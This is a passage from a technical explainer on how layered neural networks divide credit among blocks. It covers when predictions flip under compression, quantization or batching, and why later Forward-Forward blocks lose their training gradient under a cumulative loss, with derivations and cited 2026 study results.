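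Early stopping is useful because it saves computation. Yousefiramandi tested it on nine CIFAR-100 networks, stopping once the leading label was far enough ahead and choosing the required lead on separate validation images. This saved 73% of the computation on average and changed mean test accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Most images needed only the first of the four blocks. A redistribution could remove this benefit by making the first three blocks give every label the same score and leaving all the differences to the fourth. The full network would give the same answers, but stopping before the fourth block would mean guessing.

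If the blocks have unequal weights, the prediction can also depend on how the scores are split among them. If block i has weight wᵢ and block j has weight wⱼ, the two-block move changes a label's weighted total by (wᵢ − wⱼ) × q(x, y), which is zero for every q only when the weights are equal. If block 3 had four times the weight of the others, B would win the original example by 0.5, but A would win by 4.0 after the move. Yousefiramandi fitted a weight for each block on validation images. For three networks trained with the discounted running total, these weights raised test accuracy by an average of 0.6 percentage points over the plain sum. The gain is small, but it means the way these networks divided their scores held some information about the right answer that the plain sum did not use.

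The training loss can also depend on the split. With a discount of 0.7, the running total of A's lead over B at block 3 was 0.55 in the original example. After the move it is 1.0, because the earlier blocks no longer contribute to the lead and block 3 counts in full. Blocks in two networks with identical predictions can therefore receive different training signals, and further training could make the networks diverge.

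### Whether a network could make the move

The CIFAR-100 check changed how the scores were divided without changing any weights. A network would have to compute the new split to produce it itself, and whether it can depends on what later blocks take as input.

Yousefiramandi's networks come close to meeting this requirement. Each block calculates its goodness from its internal vectors, then normalizes their length and passes them to the next block. At test time, goodness contributes only to the total, so changing how block 1 calculates it would not affect later blocks. The two blocks involved would still need to calculate the same q, which is easy if q depends only on the candidate label, which every block receives. If q depends on the image, each block would have to calculate the same number from different internal vectors. This is harder and may even be impossible, because activation energy,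 one ingredient of goodness, depends on the size of a block's vectors, and normalization removes that size before the next block receives them.

In a residual network, a block's contribution to the margin is also part of the input to later blocks. Suppose the margin is the final value of one entry in the running vector, and that entry starts at zero. Block 1 adds 2 to the entry. Block 2 reads the entry and adds half of it, which is 1. Block 3 adds nothing. The margin is 3, and the direct contributions are 2, 1 and 0. If we move the 2 from block 1 to block 3, block 2 reads zero and adds nothing, so the margin falls to 2. This move is not a redistribution, because it changes the total.

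In general, let f₂(h) be what block 2 writes when the running vector is h. Moving a vector v from block 1 to block 3 preserves the output if two conditions hold:

- Block 2 writes the same thing without v, so f₂(h − v) = f₂(h).
- Block 3 writes its old output plus v, even though v is now missing from its input.

Block 2 would meet its condition if it read only the second entry, which the move does not change. Alternatively, a change to its weights could compensate for the missing vector. For example, adding a constant 1 to its output would restore the margin of 3 on this input. But on an input where block 1 would have written 4, the original margin is 4 + 2 = 6, and the repaired network would give 4 + 1 = 5. A repair that works on every input has to reconstruct the missing vector from what remains.

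Normalization makes the first condition harder to meet. Most current transformers normalize the residual stream before each layer, so removing a vector changes the scale of everything else, even for a layer that is insensitive to the vector's direction. The condition is also unlikely to hold for layers like layer 16 of OLMo, which Hinostroza and colleagues found to matter because later layers amplify its small output. If the last layer added that output instead, no later layer would amplify it.

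Some contributions can move within a single attention layer without changing any prediction. A head's output is a weighted average of vectors from different positions in the text. In models such as GPT-2, each of these vectors includes the same constant bias, and because the weights add up to 1, the average contains that bias in full. Removing the bias from the head and adding the corresponding vector to the layer's shared bias changes the contribution that direct logit attribution gives the head, but not the layer's total contribution or the input to any later layer.

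An exact move between layers is possible if one redesigns the blocks and the running vector has room to spare. In the two-entry network, block 1 could write its 2 into the second entry, which does not affect the margin directly. Block 2 would then read the second entry and add half of its value there, and block 3 would copy the result, 3, into the first entry. Call this the late-writing network and the original the early-writing network. Ignoring normalization, they give the same margin on every input, since block 2 always adds half of what block 1 wrote. Their diagnostics are very different:

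| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution, early-writing | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Direct contribution, late-writing | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Fall in margin on removal, early-writing | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Fall in margin on removal, late-writing | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Direct contributions give blocks 1 and 2 all the credit in the early-writing network and none in the late-writing one, but removing either block has the same effect in both networks. Removing block 1 lowers the margin by 3 points even in the early-writing network, where it wrote only 2, because block 2 then has nothing to halve. Only removing block 3 has a different effect in the two networks. Faithful accounts of the two networks should therefore both show that the margin depends on blocks 1 and 2, but differ on which block put it where the readout could use it. The late-writing pattern resembles the one in Qwen3-4B-Base, where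 the last layers received most of the direct credit for information that earlier heads had collected.

### What interventions can settle

Explanations can remain tied even after gathering more than a network's outputs, which is the usual response to non-identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives a 0 or a 1, and two internal units, P and Q, each copy it. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation names the units that matter and predicts what the network would output with the other units set to 0. The explanations "P", "Q" and "P and Q" all predict the output perfectly. Preferring short explanations still leaves "P" and "Q" tied, and no impartial rule can choose between them because the units are interchangeable.

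Changing one unit at a time distinguishes between the tied explanations. If the input is 0 and we set P to 1, the network outputs 1, but the explanation "Q" predicts 0. The same experiment on Q rules out "P", so only "P and Q" still fits. If at least one explanation fits perfectly, adding experiments can only shrink the set of explanations that do.

For summed block scores, intermediate outputs can narrow the set of possible splits to one. If a network outputs the class totals after every block, subtracting each set of totals from the next recovers every block's scores. If it outputs only the leading label after each block, the labels rule out some splits but still leave more than one. In the three-block example, seeing A in the lead after block 1 would rule out the redistributed version, but that observation would fit any split in which block 1 scores A highest.

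Whether a difference can be detected depends on the tools available. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet will reveal the difference. Similarly, removing block 1 causes the same 3-point drop in the early-writing and late-writing networks, so this test cannot show in which network block 1 wrote the margin directly. Joshi and colleagues also caution that removing a set of components shows only the effect of that removal on the inputs tested, and does not establish a unique location for a behavior.

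Finding the right intervention is the harder problem in a large network. In the P and Q example, the researchers knew in advance which two units to test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that real networks may have redundant pathways that matter only in certain contexts, and that nobody knows beforehand which interventions would separate them. Two incompatible explanations can both score well even on tests that swap internal states between inputs.

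### What conventions can settle

Another reply is to adopt rules that allow only one split. Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, study how far such rules can settle the split in neural networks that forecast time series. Their forecast is a sum with one term per source variable, and other variables, called modulators, can scale each term up or down. If two terms share a modulator, one can add any function of it to one term and subtract the same function from the other without changing the forecast. Yousefiramandi's proposition uses the same algebra. The ambiguity remains even when the variables are statistically independent, because it comes from the overlap between what the two terms can express.

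Kuskova and colleagues prove that the decomposition is unique under several conditions, including that the terms cannot replace one another, each scaling factor averages 1, and the data cover the full range of combinations of the variables. Normalizing the factors alone is not enough. For example, if two modulators, u and v, are always equal and the model scales a term by a factor proportional to eᵃᵘ × eᵇᵛ, the factor depends only on the sum a + b. Setting (a, b) to (1, 1) or (1.5, 0.5) therefore fits the data equally well, and more data in which u equals v will not distinguish between them.

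They also tested this in simulations with 25,000 time steps. The model found the correct modulators in all five runs when the variables were independent, but in none of the ten runs when the correlation between the two modulators was 0.99 or 1.

The condition that no term can replace another fits block scores poorly. Every block scores the same input and candidate label, so any function one block contributes could come from another unless the architecture limits what a block can compute.

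Requiring each block's scores to average zero across the classes would not solve the problem either. It would rule out adding the same amount to every class, but it would leave every block margin unchanged, so it would give no basis for choosing between margins of 1.5, 0 and −0.5 and margins of 0, 0 and 1.0.

A stricter rule can always force a unique answer. For example, choosing the split with the smallest sum of squared block scores gives every block an equal share of the totals, so each of the three blocks would add 0.33 to A's lead over B. But this split depends only on the totals and would be the same whatever the individual blocks had calculated to reach them. A convention is informative about a network only if it ties each term to something the network computes, such as the score a block actually produced or, in direct logit attribution, the vector a layer wrote.

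## Which examples can change their prediction

An exact redistribution leaves every class's total unchanged, so it cannot change a prediction. Most real changes to a network, such as rounding its weights, deleting a layer or training it further, do change the totals, so the two versions of the network can give different predictions for some examples. The margin limits which examples can change.

### The margin band

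Suppose that no class score moves by more than e on some example. At worst, the winner's score falls by e and a rival's score rises by e, which narrows the gap between them by 2e. If S is the old total, S′ the new one, y the winner and z any other class, then

S′(y) − S′(z) ≥ (S(y) − e) − (S(z) + e) = S(y) − S(z) − 2e

A rival that started more than 2e behind therefore stays behind. Since the margin is the gap to the closest rival, the prediction can flip only for examples with a margin of at most 2e. These examples make up the margin band.

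In the three-block example, the totals for A, B and C are 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5, so the margin is 1.0. If e is 0.4, A's total is at least 3.1 and B's is at most 2.9, so A still wins. If e is 0.6, A could fall to 2.9 while B rises to 3.1, and the answer would change. C could not win in either case, because it trails A by 2 points.

The limit e applies to the totals, so individual blocks can change by much more. Raising block 1's score for A by 3 and lowering block 3's by 2.9 changes A's total by only 0.1. However, limiting the change in each block also limits the change in the totals. If none of the three blocks changes any score by more than 0.1, no total changes by more than 0.3, and A keeps its lead.

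The 2e rule assumes the worst case for both classes, so knowing more about the changes can give a tighter rule. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves a tighter rule for image classifiers with altered inputs. If the prediction flips, the original margin was at most the absolute change in the original winner's score plus the largest absolute change in any other score. If A's score moved by 0.1 and the others by up to 0.6, the sum would be 0.7, so A's margin of 1.0 would rule out a flip that the 2e rule would allow.

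*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), a study of language models run at different numerical precisions, shows that the prediction changes if and only if some rival gains on the winner by more than its original gap. Here B would have to gain more than 1 point on A, or C more than 2. Adding 10 points to every class leaves both gaps unchanged, so the prediction stays the same even though e equals 10. It therefore makes sense to subtract any shift shared by all classes before measuring e.

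### When some scores move further than others

A single e has to cover the example whose scores moved the most, so one unusual example can make the band too wide to be useful. Yousefiramandi gives a version that tolerates exceptions. Call the two networks M and N. For each example, let E be the largest change in any class's total between M and N, and let Δ be the margin in M. Then, for any threshold t of zero or more,

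share of examples that flip ≤ share with Δ ≤ 2t + share with E > t

The proof splits the examples by whether E exceeds t. If E is at most t, the 2e rule applies with e = t, so an example can flip only if its margin is at most 2t. If E exceeds t, the bound allows for any example to flip. Adding the two shares gives the bound. This bound also limits the difference in accuracy, because accuracy cannot change by more than the share of examples whose predictions change.

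The following percentages are invented to show how the choice of t works:

| t | Margin at most 2t | Score change above t | Bound on flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 60% | 62% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 3% | 13% |
| 1 | 21% | 0.5% | 21.5% |
| 2 | 45% | 0% | 45% |

Raising t leaves fewer examples whose scores moved by more than t, but it puts more examples in the band. The inequality holds for every t, so one can calculate both shares over a range of thresholds and keep the lowest sum. Here, t = 0.5 guarantees that at most 13% of the measured examples flipped. A claim about new examples would need an allowance for sampling error, and it is safer to choose t on one sample and calculate the bound on another.

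The bound is uninformative once the sum reaches 100%, which happens easily when scores change a lot. Suppose network N triples every score in M. No prediction changes, but the three-block totals become 10.5, 7.5 and 4.5, so E is 7 while the margin in M is only 1. This example counts toward the first share for any t of 0.5 or more and toward the second for any t below 7, so it always counts at least once. The same is true of every example whose E is at least half its margin, so the bound can never fall below the share of such examples.

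Anyone who has E and Δ for each example can therefore get a tighter bound by counting the examples with Δ ≤ 2E, or count the flips directly if both networks' scores are available. The two-part bound is useful when less is known, for instance when an engineer has M's margins and a general estimate of how far a hardware change moves the scores, but has not yet run the new version on the same examples.

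Yousefiramandi applies the bound to changes that nearly cancel between blocks and says that the bound does not cover retrained networks. In the appendix, Yousefiramandi also suggests that the bound is tight for those networks because their disagreements include nearly equal numbers of gains and losses in correctness. That does not follow, because whether a flip helps or hurts accuracy does not show how large the margin was.

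### Why most of the band may stay put

An example in the band flips only if the scores move in the right directions. With e = 0.6 in the three-block example, A and B might both gain 0.6, leaving the margin at 1.0. If A gained 0.6 and B lost 0.6, the margin would grow to 2.2.

*Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) measured how often examples in the band change label. The study gave text classifiers the same inputs in different batches, which are groups of inputs that a computer processes together. Changing the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, this changed 375 predicted labels. All 375 examples had a probability margin of at most twice the movement in their own probabilities, as the bound requires. However, only 56.5% of all the examples that met this condition changed label.

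A fixed cutoff on the probability margin was a much worse predictor, because probabilities moved further on some inputs than on others. Catching 95% of the changes would have required flagging every example with a margin below 0.46. The share of examples whose prediction changed still fell steeply as margins grew, from 30.6% for margins under 0.01 to 0.18% for margins of 0.25 or more.

Even when the top two logits are close, far fewer than half of predictions may change. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) ran a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on sequences one at a time and then in batches of 32. The most likely next token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, and at all 62 the gap between the top two logits had been below 0.05. Only 4.3% of positions had a gap that small, and more than 95% of those kept the same top token. Repeating the unbatched run as a control changed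 nothing, so ordinary variation between runs does not explain the flips.

Predictions also change more easily when there are more classes, because the top two probabilities tend to be closer together. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, batching changed 6.2–7.8% of predictions on a five-class sentiment task, compared with about 3.1% on a two-class one, even though it moved the logits only about half as far on the five-class task.

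### Why accuracy can stay level

Many answers can change without much effect on accuracy, because flips can go in both directions:

change in accuracy = (wrong-to-right flips − right-to-wrong flips) / number of examples

This formula doesn't include changes from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy therefore stays the same whenever as many answers go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, however many answers change in total.

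In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) studied Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that picks one of several named options. They rounded the weights in its main layers to 4 bits and tested it on 800 questions from public benchmarks. Rounding changed 171 answers (21.4%): 52 went from right to wrong, 48 from wrong to right, and 71 from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. When they instead deleted the top eight of the model's 28 layers, 194 answers changed, including 53 from right to wrong and 57 from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by half a point.

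Laya answered only 37% of these questions correctly, so many of its predictions could change from one wrong answer to another. Two models that disagree on a question can't both be right, so their disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models with 95% accuracy can disagree on at most 10% of questions, while two with 60% accuracy can disagree on up to 80%. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) derives a similar limit for a single model that answers the same multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders.

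When there are only two options, every changed prediction also changes whether the answer is right. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studies language models that judge which of two responses is better, before and after quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. In one case, 4-bit quantization changed 6.37% of a Qwen2.5-7B judge's decisions. Of these, 94 changed from right to wrong and 96 from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by 0.07 points.

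Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) had already reported this pattern in larger language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They compared Llama 2 and Yi chat models with versions compressed by six quantization schemes. On seven question-answering benchmarks, accuracy usually stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers changed between right and wrong. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, one 8-bit version of Yi-6B had the same accuracy as the original to two decimal places, although 3.62% of its answers had changed between right and wrong. These figures exclude changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them raises the 3.62% to 5.20%.

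Compression changes roughly as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap in probability between the two leading options. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the margin averaged 0.758 when the answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so wrong answers were easier to change. Without this difference, compression should mostly cause losses, because a model that is usually right has more right answers to lose, and a random change to a wrong answer on a four-option question has only a one-in-three chance of landing on the right option.

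By their figures, the original model answered 63% of questions correctly. One 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones, or 3.2% and 4.9% of all questions. About half of the changed wrong answers became right, more than the one in three expected by chance, probably because the right option was often the runner-up. Quantization therefore corrected 2.4% of all answers and made 3.2% wrong, so accuracy fell by 0.8 points although 8.1% of answers changed.

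Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right tend to balance, but not always. For the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no chat training, one 8-bit scheme cut MMLU accuracy by 8 points. The reported totals imply that about 18% of answers went from right to wrong and 10% from wrong to right. There is no reason to expect equal gains and losses from a change that damages the model's knowledge or pushes it toward one option letter.

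Dutta and colleagues argue that flips matter even when accuracy holds steady, since a compressed model is meant to replace the original. When GPT-4 graded replies in open-ended conversation out of ten, the 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B scored 7.0 and the original 7.4. Dutta and colleagues present a high flip rate only as a warning that behavior has changed, which may or may not hurt a particular use.

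### Estimating how many predictions flip

The margin band gives an upper limit on the number of flips, which can be far above the actual number. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) instead derives an estimate for flips in the next token that a language model ranks first. Let g be the gap between the top two logits at a given position, and let d be the change in that gap after compression. If only these two tokens compete, the prediction flips when d is below −g, that is, when the gap shrinks by more than its original size.

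Let ρ(g) be the density of gaps, so that the share of positions with gaps in a narrow range is ρ(g) times the width of the range. If d does not depend on g, the flip rate is

∫ ρ(g) × Pr(d < −g) dg

with g running from 0 upward. When the changes are small, only gaps near zero contribute, and the density there is close to its value at zero, ρ(0). Taking ρ(0) outside the integral leaves the integral of Pr(d < −g), which equals the average amount by which gaps shrink, counting those that grow as zero. If gaps are as likely to grow as to shrink by any given amount, this is half of the average absolute change. The result is

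flip rate ≈ ρ(0) × (mean of |d|) / 2

A made-up example gives the same answer without calculus. Suppose 1% of positions have a gap below 0.1, and gaps are evenly spread near zero, so 2% have a gap below 0.2. The density is 0.1. If compression moves every gap by 0.2, up or down with equal chance, only those 2% can flip, and half of them move down. The flip rate is 1%, which matches 0.1 × 0.2 / 2.

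The estimate explains why the same compression can change many more answers on one task than on another. If one task has twice as many examples whose top two scores are nearly tied, twice as many of its answers will change, even if the scores move by the same amount on both tasks.

Felicio tested this on 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The alterations came from nine families, including several kinds of quantization and pruning (setting weights to zero), the removal of whole layers, and random noise added to the weights. The texts came from five collections: math problems, exam questions, a mix of math problems and Portuguese machine translations of exam questions, model-written continuations of encyclopedia articles, and the articles' actual text. The original and altered models read the same preceding text at every position, so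 an early difference could not cause later ones.

The assumptions held fairly well for moderate changes. Among positions with small gaps, a median of 50.4% of gaps shrank, so the changes were nearly symmetric. A median of 87% of flips came from the second-ranked token overtaking the first. For the typical model, the measured flip rate was between 0.93 and 1.09 times the estimate, depending on the collection, with no constant fitted to the data. Part of this accuracy may come from offsetting errors. The formula assumes more positions with larger gaps than there are, which raises its estimate, but it also leaves out flips in which a third token takes the lead, which lowers it.

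### Flips and total variation

The estimate requires the density of near-ties, which reports on compressed models rarely include. Felicio found a simpler rule, in which the flip rate roughly equals the average total variation. Total variation is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others, calculated as half the sum of the absolute changes in all the token probabilities. If compression moves 3% of the probability on average, roughly 3% of the model's top choices change. Across the 802 copies, the flip rate divided by the average total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the ratios were between 0.89 and 1.29.

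This relation does not follow from the margin band, although the band does give a limit. A flip requires the winner's lead in probability to disappear, and total variation at that position must be at least half that lead. For any threshold h, it follows that

flip rate ≤ share of positions with a lead below h + 2 × (average total variation) / h

This has the same two parts as Yousefiramandi's bound. The second part uses Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be large when its average is small. The condition held at all 2.76 million flipped positions that Felicio checked. But the typical flip rate was only 16% of the limit, so the near-equality of flips and total variation must come from how compression usually changes the probabilities.

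The ratio stays near 1 because two effects roughly cancel. If only two tokens competed and gaps were evenly spread, the average probability moved would equal the flip rate. In real models, large gaps are less common than small ones, which raises the number of flips per unit of total variation. But other tokens also gain and lose probability without affecting the winner, which lowers that number. Felicio added simulated random noise to the original models' logits, matching the overall size of each copy's change, and predicted the ratio with a median error of about 3%. Most of the compression methods tested seem to act much like random noise in this respect.

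Many reports instead give the KL divergence, another measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For small changes, the gap between two logits moves in proportion to the size of the change, while KL divergence grows with its square, so the number of flips grows roughly with the square root of KL divergence. But the number of flips at a given KL divergence varied fourfold across models and text collections, mainly because a few tokens with large changes can dominate the average. When Felicio compared pairs of copies across models and collections, the copy with the lower KL divergence had more flips in 10.8% of pairs. The copy with the lower total variation had more flips in only 1.3%.

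### Where the relations fail

All these estimates become less reliable when the changes are large. With weights rounded to 2 bits, 94–100% of top choices changed, so gaps near zero no longer explained the flips and the square-root relation broke down. Total variation remained usable, with ratios at 75–98% of their usual values.

The ratio also varies with the text. It was 1.00 on math problems and 1.21 on natural text. In a first test on computer code, all eight models had ratios between 0.98 and 1.05, but in a later test on new models, the median was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo. Felicio fixed the criteria for both tests before generating the data, so these failures are as informative as the successes.

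Rounding affects the results for very small changes. In bfloat16, logits can take only certain values, spaced 0.0625 to 0.25 apart in these models. The top two logits were exactly tied at a median of 1.16% of positions, and these ties accounted for most of the flips under the smallest changes. Because the gap between the top two logits could not fall between zero and the smallest spacing, the method for estimating the density of gaps at zero returned an impossible negative number in 50 of 54 cases. Felicio therefore recalculated the final logits in a 32-bit format for analyses that used the gaps.

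Removing layers can break the relation between flips and total variation. Khan and Tiwari tested this on Laya, using new questions of the kinds Laya had been trained on. The median ratio of flips to total variation was 0.92 for rounded weights, close to Felicio's result, but 0.07 for deleted layers. On their full set of 1,494 machine-written test questions, deleting the top eight layers moved 61% of the probability on average but changed only 2.4% of answers. The shortened model gave much flatter probabilities but usually kept the same option on top, much like the tripled-score example in reverse. Dividing all its logits by one fitted number restored most of the match between confidence and accuracy without changing any answer.

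Felicio's results on layer removal were weaker, with flips about 5% below what the KL relation predicted, but they covered only 24 of the 802 copies. The effect in Laya also depends on the model. Deleting six layers changed 3.7% of one model's answers across all test questions, compared with 21.4% for a similar model built on a different base.

Finally, the token flip rate does not measure the change in task accuracy. Felicio compared two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL divergence on math problems and nearly the same flip rate. One lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. A few changed tokens can make a calculation wrong, while many others only affect its wording.

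### How well small margins mark the examples that flip

Even where the size of the flip rate is hard to predict, the original margin often identifies the examples at risk. Khan and Tiwari measured this with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped example had a smaller original margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one. A value of 0.5 would mean that the margin was no help, and 1 would mean that it separated the two groups perfectly. On the 1,494 machine-written questions, the results were:

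| Change to the model | Answers changed | AUROC of the original margin |
|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 0.5% | 0.99 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 5.4% | 0.91 |
| Weights rounded to 3 bits | 15.3% | 0.78 |
| Top 8 of 28 layers deleted | 2.4% | 0.91 |
| 4 of 16 attention heads removed per layer | 27.4% | 0.72 |

The margin was most useful for predicting which examples would flip when the change was mild. When a change is large and uneven, examples with large margins also flip, and the original margin is less useful for predicting which ones. Margins also help explain why compression changed more answers to unfamiliar questions. Only 4% of familiar questions had a margin below 1, compared with 59% of the unfamiliar public benchmark questions. Rounding to 4 bits changed 4.3% of answers to the familiar questions and 21.4% of answers to the benchmark questions.

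Ok and colleagues found the same pattern without altering the model. They reordered the options in multiple-choice questions, using 41 models and 12 benchmarks. The gap in probability between the two leading options separated questions whose answer changed from the rest with a median AUROC of 0.85. Small gaps are more common among wrong answers, but difficulty does not seem to fully explain the result, because the gap also separated the two groups among questions that a model got wrong in every order.

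*The Vulnerability Window* measured margins in units of the typical noise that quantization added to each model. Its main tests used reward models, which score responses for quality, so the difference between two scores decides which response is better. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9% and 100% of flips had an original margin of less than two units. For reward models, a calculation assuming normally distributed noise predicted more flips than occurred, so it was a cautious estimate. It was not reliably cautious for language models that judged responses directly. For one judge, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did, because the model also changed its answer on comparisons with margins of three to five units, where normally distributed noise would almost never cause a flip.

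The margin is a much better guide to which predictions will change than the size of the change inside the network. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* compared cases where lower numerical precision changed a language model's output with cases where it did not. The margins of the two groups differed by a factor of about 150, but how far the layers' outputs had shifted did not distinguish them.

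## Why a deep block's measured contribution can collapse during training

Training can leave a network's later blocks with very small margins of their own, even when the whole network is accurate. Yousefiramandi found this in Forward-Forward networks and derived a possible reason from the training loss. Once the earlier blocks separate the right label from a wrong one, the loss hardly changes when a later block widens the gap. The derivation is exact, but a later experiment showed that it does not fully explain the collapse.

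### Training without a backward pass

Most networks learn by backpropagation. After each forward pass, an error signal travels back from the output through every layer, and each weight moves in the direction that lowers a single loss computed at the output. Forward-Forward training replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass and gives every layer its own loss.

The Forward-Forward algorithm uses two forward passes, one on positive examples and one on negative examples. In the standard version, which *On Advancements of the Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes, a positive example is an image with its correct label written into it, and a negative example has a wrong label instead. A layer's goodness is the sum of its squared activations. Training pushes goodness above a threshold for positive examples and below it for negative ones. The algorithm normalizes activations between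 layers. Otherwise, a layer could reach high goodness just by passing on a long vector from the previous layer.

Because Forward-Forward passes no gradient between layers, the computer doesn't have to store every layer's activations for a backward pass, but accuracy is lower. According to *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (2026), Hinton's original networks reached about 59% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, roughly 35 points below convolutional networks trained with backpropagation. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, found that the gap widened as language models grew. Forward-Forward's perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, was 3.7 times backpropagation's at 7 million parameters and 9.2 times at 124 million.

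In *SymBa*, Lee and Song (2023) traced part of the problem to the threshold. A sum of squares can grow without limit but cannot fall below zero, so late in training only the negative examples still produce a gradient. They replaced the two threshold terms with a single loss on the difference between positive and negative goodness. With the same labeling method, this cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 49.6% to 41.2%.

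Yousefiramandi uses the same kind of loss but trains blocks of several layers, with backpropagation inside each block but not between blocks. Negative examples pair either an image with a wrong label or a label with the wrong image. To pick a wrong label, the trainer scores several at random and keeps the highest-scoring one.

### How the cumulative loss weakens the gradient

Lorberbom, Gat and colleagues (2024) argued in *Layer Collaboration in the Forward-Forward Algorithm* that layers trained separately fail to work together, and proposed a version of the algorithm that lets them collaborate. Yousefiramandi's cumulative loss, which uses the discounted running total of block margins, takes this general approach.

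Let m be the block's own margin on an example, meaning its goodness for the positive version minus its goodness for the negative one. Let P be the sum of the earlier blocks' margins on that example, and let γ be the weight on this history. The loss is

ℓ(u) = log(1 + exp(−βu)), with u = m + γP

Yousefiramandi sets β to 4. The slope of this loss has size β / (1 + exp(βu)), which is 2 when u is 0, 0.07 when u is 1, and 0.001 when u is 2. The gradient is therefore large for examples near the boundary and almost zero for those well past it.

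With γ = 0, the block is on its own and u equals m. With a positive γ, the earlier margins can carry u into the flat part of the curve whatever the block itself does. To find the size of this effect, compare the gradients that the two losses give the block's weights. Training treats P as a fixed number, so by the chain rule each gradient is the slope of the loss times the gradient of m. The gradient of m is the same in both cases and cancels, which leaves the ratio of the slopes:

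R = (1 + exp(βm)) / (1 + exp(β(m + γP)))

R is the fraction of the local gradient that survives when the loss includes the history. If neither m nor P is negative, then

exp(−βγP) ≤ R ≤ 2 × exp(−βγP)

Multiplying the numerator and denominator of R by exp(−βγP) rewrites R as exp(−βγP) times the fraction (1 + exp(βm)) / (exp(−βγP) + exp(βm)). The fraction's denominator is between exp(βm) and 1 + exp(βm), so the fraction is between 1 and 1 + exp(−βm), which is at most 2 when m is zero or more. R also never exceeds 1 when P is zero or more.

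In one trained CIFAR-10 network with γ = 0.7, the second block had an average margin of 2.36, and the first block had supplied 1.76. The exponent in R's numerator is 4 × 2.36 = 9.44 and the exponent in its denominator is 4 × (2.36 + 0.7 × 1.76) = 14.37, so R is about 0.007. The cumulative loss therefore gives the second block less than 1% of the gradient that a purely local loss would give at those margins. With these settings, each additional point of margin from the first block divides R by about 16.

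The local gradient is itself tiny at a margin of 2.36, so losing 99% of it costs little. The loss matters more when a block still has something to learn. If A is the right answer in the three-block example, block 3 has a margin of −0.5 and the earlier margins add up to 1.5, so R is 0.11. Block 3 would get about a ninth of the local gradient that would correct it. (R lies above the upper bound, 0.03, because m is negative.)

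When P is negative, R can exceed 1, and the history then strengthens the gradient instead of weakening it. In the trained CIFAR-10 networks, m and P were both zero or more for about 96% of test examples at every block. The result also covers only one term of the loss, and Yousefiramandi's blocks train on several others, including one for reconstructing the block's input.

### The free-riding index

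Yousefiramandi calls the effect free-riding, since later blocks inherit a task that earlier ones have largely done, and measures it with a free-riding index:

F = average over examples of (1 − min(1, R))

The index is 0 when the history removes none of the gradient and approaches 1 when it removes almost all of it. The table gives the results for the same network on 1,024 test images, each with one random wrong label. It also gives the margins in a network trained without the history term. R is calculated from the average margins.

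| Block | Own margin, no history | Own margin, γ = 0.7 | Earlier margins, γ = 0.7 | R | Free-riding index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.75 | 1.76 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 2.26 | 2.36 | 1.76 | 0.007 | 0.930 |
| Third | 2.49 | 1.29 | 4.12 | below 0.0001 | 0.952 |
| Fourth | 2.54 | 0.67 | 5.41 | below 0.000001 | 0.955 |

(Yousefiramandi counts from zero, so the last three rows are blocks 1 to 3 in the original.)

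The fourth block's margin is about a quarter of what it is without the history. But the second block's margin is slightly larger than its counterpart's, even though the block lost 93% of its gradient as measured by the index. A block can therefore still be healthy when attenuation is strong at the end of training.

In the last two columns, less than a millionth of the gradient remains at the fourth block's average margins, but an index of 0.955 means that 4.5% remains on average. The difference comes from a minority of examples on which the earlier blocks did poorly, where R is close to 1 or above it. The cumulative loss therefore concentrates a later block's training on examples that are still unsolved, which could be a sensible division of labor even though it lowers the block's average margin.

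Yousefiramandi also measured each loss term's share of a block's total gradient, dividing the length of that term's gradient by the length of the total. The cumulative term's share fell from 25% in the first block to 11%, 5% and 3% in the next three. In the network without history, it fell only from 26% to 18%. However, the first network also had an auxiliary loss that the second lacked, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of history. The auxiliary loss had a share of 6% in the first block and 52–72% in the others, which would by itself make the cumulative term's share look smaller.

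### Four repairs

The simplest fix is to set γ to 0, which drops the history term. R is then 1 for every example, and each block trains on its own margin.

A second repair keeps the history but reduces its weight on easy examples. If H is the total goodness that earlier blocks gave an input, the weight becomes

0.7 × sigmoid(τ(κ − H))

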